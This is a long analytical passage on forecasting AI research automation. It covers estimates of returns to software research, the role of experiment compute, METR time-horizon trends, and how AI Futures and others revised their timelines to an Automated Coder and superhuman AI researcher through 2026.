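When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, its workforce grows in proportion to S. If experiments are not a constraint, the Jones equation becomes

(dS/dt)/S = k·S^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises with S only if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1.

When λ is 1, each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1.2, a doubling makes software 2.3 times as efficient and the AI workforce 2.3 times as large, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If r is 0.8, the workforce becomes 1.7 times as large, so the next doubling takes 15% more time.

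When r is below 1, software progress can't keep accelerating without more chips, but it can still be fast because companies will probably keep buying them. If research input grows in proportion to both compute and software efficiency (S), the long-run growth rate of S is r/(1−r) times the growth rate of compute. With r at 0.8 and compute doubling every year, software efficiency would eventually grow 16-fold a year.

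### Estimating r from two growth rates

While people did nearly all the research, software efficiency and research input both grew fairly steadily. In that situation the long-run formula from the Jones equation, g_S = (λ/β)·g_R, gives r directly:

r = g_S / g_R

Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor, so threefold growth is a rate of 1.1 and 2.3-fold growth is a rate of 0.85. If algorithms improve threefold a year while a company's staff grows 2.3-fold, and staff is the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

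As with the economy-wide figures for λ and β, data from steady growth determine only the ratio of the two exponents. Timeline models have separate values for each exponent, which makes their assumptions look more different than they are. In the AI Futures Model, β is only 0.315. But because the model penalizes both coders and experiment compute, doubling both inputs raises throughput by about 0.6 of a doubling, which implies a ratio r of about 1.9. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an r of about 1.4.

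The division also assumes that software growth has had time to adjust to the growth of its inputs. Hiring at AI companies sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If staff grows 2.3-fold a year and λ is 0.5, half of the adjustment to a new growth rate takes about 20 months, and the ratio understates r until the adjustment is complete. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant rate of software progress but consider the evidence for it quite weak, since progress may have sped up when reasoning models arrived.

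### Published estimates

Forethought published two estimates of r in 2025. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast software efficiency doubles with how fast research inputs grow, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden used computer vision and estimated a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found an r below 1 for computer chess.

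Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They counted papers instead of people because some researchers produce more than others. For output, they had only one average rate of software progress per field, taken from earlier studies, so they assumed that the rate had been constant. They also estimated r for OpenAI from its staff and compute.

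| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | various | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
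| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI, staff and compute | 0.96 | not given |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges for Ho and Whitfill's three fields are 90% intervals, while those for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. Most of these ranges include 1. The two computer vision estimates agree closely, but they cover the same field and come from much the same method, so their agreement adds little evidence.

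Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, but that estimate measures research input by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out relevant work from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would overcount the input, because most of them contributed nothing to language models.

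Chess has the best output data, since the ratings of chess programs give a full record over time rather than a single average. It also has the lowest central estimate of the three fields that have a published one. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that r is above 1 for software in general.

### Counting experiment compute as an input

All of these figures rest on comparing r with 1, which is correct only if research input grows in proportion to S. With fixed chips and a Cobb-Douglas function, a forecaster must first multiply r by labor's weight, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third.

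The OpenAI estimate shows the calculation in full. Compute spending grew at a rate of 1.3 and staff at 0.85, while training algorithms improved at 1.1. Combined research input therefore grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96 (the compute-only forecast used 0.95), and a third of that is 0.32. The same reduction lowers r from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models.

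The conclusion that every estimate then falls below 1 is correct only for the central values, because the upper end of the range for language models is still 1.07, down from 3.21. If compute's weight is 0.59, the low end of its range, the upper end is 1.32 for language models and 1.11 for reinforcement learning.

A threefold reduction may be too small for the paper-based estimates. That reduction is right if the number of papers tracks combined research input. If the number of papers tracks only the number of researchers, r also includes the effect of compute growth. On the OpenAI figures, dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives 1.29, about four times the correct 0.32.

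The argument's weak point is its premise. If better software also proportionally lowers the compute required for experiments, as Davidson argues, the estimates need no reduction. The OpenAI estimate would then be 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the numerator, g_S, differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli combines four of them. His main source is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which used the prices of openly released models to infer how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen. The other three concern training and include the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) for language models. GovAI uses a faster, more recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The last column below divides each rate by 0.86, Tadepalli's figure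 for the growth of research staff.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Growth rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, language models, recent rate | 6.3-fold | 1.85 | 2.15 |
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training compute, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) | 0.92 | 1.07 |
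| Training compute, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the running-cost estimate and a sixth to each of the three older training estimates, for an average of 0.92. Dropping the lowest estimate and splitting its weight equally between the other two training estimates raises the average to 1.06 and r from 1.07 to 1.24. His result is close to 1 partly because of how he weighted conflicting sources.

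Prices have fallen faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI study found declines between 9-fold and 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Prices are a poor measure of S, though, because they also depend on the cost of chips, which falls about 1.3-fold a year in the data Tadepalli uses, and on what companies choose to charge. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than usual, which Tadepalli says cuts running costs about tenfold but takes 10 to 100 times the training compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing its training compute to get these savings.

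The lowest row in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the differences to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from changes that help equally at every scale.

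Suppose a design halves the compute needed for a small training run but cuts the compute for a run a thousand times larger by 95%. As a company scales up, the design's advantage grows from 2-fold to 20-fold without any new discovery. Historical data include the extra tenfold gain in software progress, even though it came from growing compute. GovAI accepts that this biases estimates of r upward, so r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

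The correct rate for a company with a fixed stock of chips is probably well above 0.09. Such a company would already have very large clusters, and its researchers could still discover new methods that work at that scale. The lowest row excludes both those discoveries and the gains that came only from scaling up.

Better training data raises a similar problem. Ho and Whitfill say that if most software progress came from data, a software-only acceleration would be less likely. It's hard to know how much did from the studies behind the estimates, because the data in their records wasn't held constant while the algorithms changed. Training old and new algorithms on the same data would separate the effect of the algorithms from the effect of the data.

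AI could also produce better data. In mathematics and coding, models already generate their own attempts and learn from those that succeed, and GovAI thinks AI research offers similarly fast feedback. Progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An r estimated from coding or mathematics could therefore be too high for AI capabilities in general.

### Who counts as a researcher

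The denominator is just as hard to estimate, because the available growth rates for staff vary widely. If we take Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 for software progress, the implied r depends heavily on whose effort we count.

| Research input | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 |
| OpenAI staff, Epoch AI's estimate in the compute-only forecast | 1.6-fold | 2.0 |
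| OpenAI staff, Ho and Whitfill's estimate | 2.3-fold | 1.1 |
| AI company headcount since ChatGPT | 2.4-fold | 1.05 |
| OpenAI staff and compute combined | 3.2-fold | 0.8 |

If leading companies produce nearly all the useful ideas, an r near 1 is reasonable. If they depend on ideas from a wider field that grows slowly, the correct denominator is smaller and r is higher. Ho and Whitfill lean toward this correction, but they point out that outside ideas may be less useful because they may not work at frontier scale.

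Company headcounts include people who do no research. If an AI company's sales and product teams grow faster than its research teams, its headcount growth overstates the growth in research input, which makes r look too low.

A forecaster who uses the latest rate of software progress but counts only human staff will make the opposite error and overestimate r. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of research labor in the period he studied, but that assumption won't hold for newer data. If AI made researchers 2.5 times as productive over two years, as in Kwa's central estimate for mid-2026, research labor would have grown by an extra 0.46 a year. Adding this to 0.86 lowers the implied r from 1.07 to 0.70, unless software progress sped up as well.

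Software progress and staff growth should also be measured over the same period. Tadepalli's staff growth rates mostly begin in late 2022, whereas his three training estimates cover roughly the decade from 2012, before the hiring boom. He acknowledges the mismatch. Dividing progress from the earlier period by the faster staff growth of the later one gives an r that is too low.

### The same r at different speeds

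In the equation for automated research, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). How quickly progress would accelerate therefore depends on the difference between λ and β, and can't be calculated from r, their ratio, even if r is known exactly.

GovAI calculates how fast progress would accelerate by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. The calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of compute or data, and it leaves out any initial jump in pace when millions of AI researchers start work.

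A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and trust only the ratio, but GovAI's timing depends on the separate values.

| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
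| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| 0.47 (a third of 1.40) | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% | never |

The second row keeps r the same but uses a λ of 0.5, the value AI Futures uses for coding labor. The acceleration then takes almost four years instead of a year and a half, and software has to become about 15 million times as efficient instead of about 360 times. GovAI notes that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much room is left. An acceleration that needs a 15-million-fold improvement is much more likely to run into those limits before progress becomes ten times as fast.

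The third row applies Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction for fixed experiment compute to GovAI's numbers. With this reduction, progress slows from the start, and each doubling takes almost 50% longer than the one before.

### More AI workers or better ones

So far we have assumed that each gain in software efficiency adds AI researchers in proportion. The actual effect depends on the kind of gain. Better software may let a company run the same AI on fewer chips, which gives it more researchers, or train a more capable AI with the same compute, which gives it better ones.

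GovAI works through both cases in its supplement. When software reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, research input is exactly proportional to S. GovAI estimates that such a workforce would number about 20 million, give or take a factor of about ten. It gets this figure by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that AI models used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI able to do expert research needs no more compute to run than today's systems.

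When software improves training instead, GovAI has to assume that a twofold gain in training efficiency is worth twice as many researchers, which it calls potentially questionable. If the effective number of researchers grows only as S^c, the condition for acceleration becomes c·r > 1. With r at 1.26, c must exceed about 0.79, so even a modest shortfall from c = 1 would stop the acceleration.

Smarter AI may also be worth far more than additional copies. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would arguably change little. But software progress has plausibly been much slower when measured by intelligence instead of saved compute, which lowers r. Most existing estimates of r are based on training efficiency, while the number of AI workers that a fixed set of chips can support depends on how efficiently the models run. Nobody knows how closely returns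 to research on training efficiency match returns to research on running efficiency.

Tadepalli's model separates gains in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from gains in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. He points out that in the standard Jones model, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, no number of less capable workers can do a task that is beyond all of them.

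He finds that a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips, with a fixed human staff, requires both kinds of gain to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at its own tasks while the remaining human tasks hold up the research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labor over more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labor

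capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1−σ) × growth of research labor]

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Progress eventually accelerates only if the lower of the two returns is above 1.

The 1.07 in the earlier table measures returns for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which nobody outside the companies can observe directly. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals. He therefore uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

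He uses 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions to estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks. Among long tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, far above the threshold.

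This number is uncertain. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the estimate for long research projects is an extrapolation. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour instead of four reduces the capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks also can't substitute for one another at all, as in Kwa's model, the returns fall to about 0.5. The tasks also represent AI research poorly, because METR designed them to have clear goals and automatic scoring.

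To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (acceleration) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. It follows largely from an efficiency estimate, and lowering that estimate by about 6% would bring it to the threshold. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would. An acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

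The model leaves out experiment compute, which makes its 49% figure too high if experiments are scarce. Giving compute two thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill do, would reduce the central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.27, unless better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. The model also leaves out acceleration from superhuman research taste, which the AI Futures modelers consider important.

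### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues studied the feedback in today's companies rather than in a future with full automation. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI can speed up progress in AI capabilities even if outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute, don't grow. According to GovAI, they found that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached this threshold, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

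Tadepalli explains that their calculation uses reduced-form elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another overall, without modeling the individual tasks behind the response. This approach needs fewer assumptions than his own but makes less use of historical data. To estimate returns to research, it also requires figures on how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI workers, and companies publish little of this information.

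In the Jones equation, feedback can be too weak today even if r is above 1. Progress accelerates on its own when a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by more than 1/r percent. With r at 1.39, that threshold is about 0.72%. Under full automation, research effort rises by 1%, so progress accelerates. If people still do much of the work and a 1% gain in AI labor adds only 0.33% to research effort, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

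Reports of automation don't show how much research effort rises as AI improves. GovAI cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If that work consisted mostly of tasks that rarely delay a project, a 1% improvement in AI would raise research effort by much less than 0.26%. The increase could be larger if AI also speeds up the work that people still lead.

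*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a reason to doubt that experiments in the next year or two will settle the question. While AI can do only part of the research, it will use up the improvements within its reach and its returns will diminish. Researchers could observe these diminishing returns even if a later system that can do all of the research would make progress accelerate.

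## How these choices move forecast dates

When AI Futures released its new model in December 2025, it ran both that model and the older AI 2027 horizon model with Lifland's median parameters. The older model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures divides the five-year difference into four parts.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
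| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiment compute becomes an input to software progress | 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

The two-year delay comes from adding diminishing returns to research and assuming less uplift from partly capable AI. A delay of this size is plausible because diminishing returns alone added more than two years in the earlier simplified calculation.

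Three of the five years of delay therefore come from the research equation. Slower growth of compute and staff is a separate forecast about chips and hiring, but it delays the milestone only because the equation ties progress to the growth of inputs. Most of the fifth year (0.6 years) comes from data showing that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. AI Futures says that, overall, its modeling changes altered its views more than new evidence did.

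The division is approximate because the effects interact. For example, slower compute growth delays the forecast more in a model where software progress needs experiments. The total also depends on which version of the old model is the starting point. The January 2027 date comes from the version in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. With exponential growth, the old model's date was September 2028, and the revision shrinks to three and a quarter years.

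Lifland's own forecast moved less than his model's did. He had distrusted the earlier model and forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the model did. In December 2025, his result from the new model was late 2030 for an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone. He again chose a later date, about 2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

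### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending projections, which run to 2030, and applied their rule that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. They assumed that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, and that after 2030 spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, AI can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

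The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon and so reaches the one-month mark later. More of the wait falls after the projected slowdown begins in about 2028. If growth drops to a quarter of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began takes four years, a delay of three, and one that was two years away takes eight, a delay of six.

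Whitfill and colleagues also ran the version in which each further increase in the horizon takes more compute than the last. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability then rises from two years to seven. They regard the main forecast as a lower bound if returns to compute do diminish in this way.

These dates are mainly illustrative. The 2029 baseline extends the 2019–2025 trend. If the faster growth since 2024 continues, AI will pass more milestones before compute slows, and the delays will be shorter.

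### Difficulty and the speed of automation

Kwa's model gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. In most of his simulations, by 2035 software is at least 1,000 times as efficient as at the start and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. When he varied each parameter while drawing the others from their usual ranges, β and the speed of automation moved the date most and the other parameters had modest effects, according to METR's note.

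A higher β or slower automation delays every step toward 99% automation and weakens the feedback from AI to research.

Even so, neither parameter moves the median far by itself. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date is still 2034. Changing the automation parameter moves the date to 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% of tasks automated takes more than about a 37-fold increase in efficiency. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion is too strong, because his ranges are educated guesses and he draws the parameters independently. If a single mistaken belief made him underestimate both β and the difficulty of automation, the two errors would add up.

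Labor's share of the exponents has surprisingly little effect on forecast dates, given its importance in arguments over a software-only acceleration. Kwa attributes this to the fast growth of both labor and compute. Suppose AI does half of the research tasks, v is 0.35, and effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Human staff doubles each year and automation frees people for the remaining tasks, so effective labor grows about threefold. Compute grows 2.6-fold. With a + z held at 0.9, raising labor's share from 0.12 to 0.35 increases the growth of research output only from 2.40-fold to 2.47-fold a year.

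The weights on labor and compute also matter little after 2029, because both inputs roughly double each year and an average of two similar growth rates hardly depends on how they are weighted. Hiring in the model slows to 10% a year, but AI does most of the tasks by then, and each further advance in automation raises effective labor more. The weights would matter a great deal if the supply of chips stopped growing while AI labor continued to multiply, but Kwa's forecast doesn't include that case.

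### A harsher penalty on parallel work

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the "best guess" settings and from 2027 to 2029 with the "aggressive" settings. With another set of parameters, the delay is three years.

A λ of 0.1 is extreme. Ten times the research input would make progress only 26% faster, compared with five times as fast when λ is 0.7. The lowest value proposed for current forecasts, 0.4, should cause a shorter delay. The delay stays within a few years because effective compute also grows for other reasons in the model. Companies keep spending more on chips, which raises training compute even if researchers work poorly in parallel.

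The delays are shorter under aggressive settings because the penalty has less time to take effect. The same is true of most of the choices in these models. If a forecaster expects automation in two years, a large error in λ or β can change the date only slightly, while the same error could shift a longer forecast by many years.

### One gap under different assumptions

A simple calculation shows how the equations produce a forecast in years. Suppose an AI that can automate research needs 100,000 times today's effective compute. On Kwa's automation curve, with v at 0.35, that increase would raise the automated share of research tasks from a third to about 97%. Suppose also that a is 0.25, z is 0.65 and β is 0.6, and that each year labor doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold.

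With growth rates in natural logarithms, software efficiency grows in the long run at

g_S = (0.25 × ln 2 + 0.65 × ln 2.6) / 0.6 = 1.32

Training compute grows at ln 2.6, or 0.96, so effective compute grows at 2.28. The gap takes

ln 100,000 / 2.28 = 5.1 years

Now halve compute growth on a log scale, to 1.6-fold a year, and keep hiring unchanged.

| Case | Yearly growth of software efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to close the gap |
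|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 9.8-fold | 5.1 |
| Compute growth halves | 2.2-fold | 3.6-fold | 9.0 |
| Compute growth halves, but algorithms don't need experiments | 3.8-fold | 6.1-fold | 6.4 |

The slowdown adds almost four years to the forecast when software progress depends on experiment compute, but only 1.3 years when it doesn't. A forecaster who counts only the effect of smaller training runs therefore misses about two thirds of the delay.

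The calculation omits automation and uses long-run growth rates, so it assumes that software progress slows as soon as chip purchases do. In the Jones equation, software progress slows gradually, and allowing for this reduces the 9.0 years to 8.3. Adding Kwa's automation curve, with AI doing a third of research tasks at the start, reduces the two main results further, to roughly 4.7 years without the slowdown and 7.6 years with it. AI assistance therefore makes up for little of the lost compute.

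### What a fit to today's growth hides

Modelers usually set their parameters to reproduce the recent growth of software efficiency. This is sensible, but steady growth determines only the ratio of a and z to β, not β itself.

Forecasts that share this ratio match until input growth slows. In the table, a and z change in proportion to β, so software efficiency always starts out growing 3.8-fold a year. The middle columns use the same 100,000-fold gap and include the gradual adjustment to slower growth.

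| β | Years to close the gap if inputs keep growing | Years if compute growth halves | Rise in software efficiency over ten years if all inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 210-fold |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 39-fold |
| 1 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 14-fold |

After hiring and chip purchases stop growing, today's research effort continues to produce large percentage gains in software for years if β is low, but progress fades quickly if β is high.

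β matters more in Kwa's sensitivity analysis because he sets it independently of a and z. He matches only the current growth of software efficiency, which he puts at fivefold a year. With a at 0.25 and z at 0.65, current growth is below its long-run rate and will rise if β is 0.3, but is above that rate and will fall if β is 1. Without automation, the gap takes 3.6 years if β is 0.3 and 6.2 years if it is 1, even if input growth never slows.

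Keeping the exponents in proportion assumes that progress has already settled at its long-run rate, while varying β alone allows current progress to be unusually fast or slow for its inputs. A good record of software efficiency over the past several years would help in choosing between the two methods, but estimates of its growth are too rough for this.

### The curve of the horizon trend

In the original AI Futures Model, the assumed change in difficulty from one doubling of the time horizon to the next can matter more than any of these choices, although it is outside the research equation. Varying this assumption alone can move the forecast date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

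The effect is so large because the forecast covers many doublings. Suppose an Automated Coder is 15 doublings away and the next one will take six months. If every doubling takes equally long, the wait is seven and a half years. It falls to four years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and rises to almost sixteen if each takes 10% more. A change of 10% per doubling would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data.

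Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, tried the exponential version with his own parameters. His date for an Automated Coder became five years later, 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, which seemed to match recent progress, the date was 2030. He prefers a faster-than-exponential curve because he expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and no exponential trend reaches an unlimited horizon in finite time. This is a reasonable argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that this will happen before AI automates coding.

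| Choice | Model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns and lower early uplift | AI Futures | 2 years later |
| Experiment compute as an input | AI Futures | 1 year later |
| OpenAI's projected compute slowdown, one-month tasks | Whitfill and colleagues | 4 years later at 50% reliability, 7 at 80% |
| β of 0.9 | Kwa | about 2 years later |
| λ of 0.1 instead of 0.7, on all research input | Davidson | 2 to 5 years later |
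| Exponential instead of faster-than-exponential horizon growth | AI Futures, Kokotajlo's parameters | 5 years later |
| Whole range of horizon curvature | AI Futures | 21 years between the earliest and latest dates |

The rows use different milestones, and the last row compares two extremes while most of the others compare two specific assumptions. Even allowing for these differences, the horizon curve affects forecast dates at least as much as any single choice about research.

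A sensitivity analysis of the AI Futures Model shows a similar pattern. The date of an Automated Coder depends heavily on the horizon's curvature, its present doubling time and the horizon that full coding automation requires. The effect of losing 90% of experiment compute, the gain from unlimited coders and the speed at which AI improves its research taste matter more for how long it takes to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Someone who only wants to know when AI will automate coding can therefore learn more from new capability data than from a better estimate of σ.

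### New horizon data in April 2026

The horizon data had a large effect on the forecasters' first revision of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They had switched to a newer version of METR's horizon measurements and added results for three recent models. Because of the faster trend, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

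Those two changes are enough to explain roughly all of Kokotajlo's revision. At the start of 2026 he expected to wait almost four years. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 reduces that to less than three years, and cutting the threshold to a third of its length removes about one and a half doublings, or another six months. The forecasters did not cite the elasticity between labor and compute, the parallelization exponent or β as reasons for the revision. They updated their estimate of current coding uplift to account for the passage of time, but listed this as a minor change.

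### Uplift and revenue in August

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the method more than the dates in their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wanted to rely less on the time horizon, because forecasters disagree about its curvature and nobody knows what length corresponds to full coding automation. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers.

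They give uplift the most weight. The simplest form of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Lifland had meant to interpolate this same quantity in the AI 2027 model. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles coding speed, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

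A shorter doubling time would bring that date forward. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters corrected for an unusually capable model in the later survey and got a doubling time of three and a half months, which would put the Automated Coder in November 2027. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant bias would affect the doubling time less than the uplift estimate itself, but the bias could grow as staff become more enthusiastic about AI.

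The forecasters observed that a leading company's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They guessed what revenue would correspond to full coding automation, then used that trend to calculate the capability required. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, so it is a less direct guide than uplift.

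All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own parameters.

The August revision also added the time needed to train new AI models. AI Futures Project had treated software improvements as taking effect immediately, although a company must train a new model to use many of them. This change made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. After preliminary results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI improves its research taste, which had the opposite effect.

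Another correction changed the model's fit to current progress. The earlier fit treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. That was nearly true when AI helped very little, but once AI contributes noticeably, it makes the estimate of the effective compute behind recent gains too low, and therefore the predicted date of an Automated Coder too early.

After all these changes, the August dates were only slightly earlier than the April ones. The forecast still used the December 2025 projections for compute and staff growth, although Halstead had since come to expect more investment in AI. If he is right, the assumed slowdown that added a year to the AI 2027 date may have been too severe.

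A reader pointed out in a discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts remained far apart. In April, their medians for an Automated Coder differed by two years, though both used the same equations. Agreeing on how labor and compute combine has not been enough for them to agree on when automation will arrive.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change came in November. In August, even Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Thezvi) quotes Lifland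 as saying that his median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason was a METR report on AI progress at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes. They combined the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests into an index and compared its growth before and after October 2025. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after it, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

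METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, they had estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of that scenario's speed.

Unlike the horizon data behind the April revision, this evidence combines new capability data, which show test scores rising faster, with an estimate of how much AI research labor contributes. It therefore bears on the research equation, and it fits poorly with the December 2025 version.

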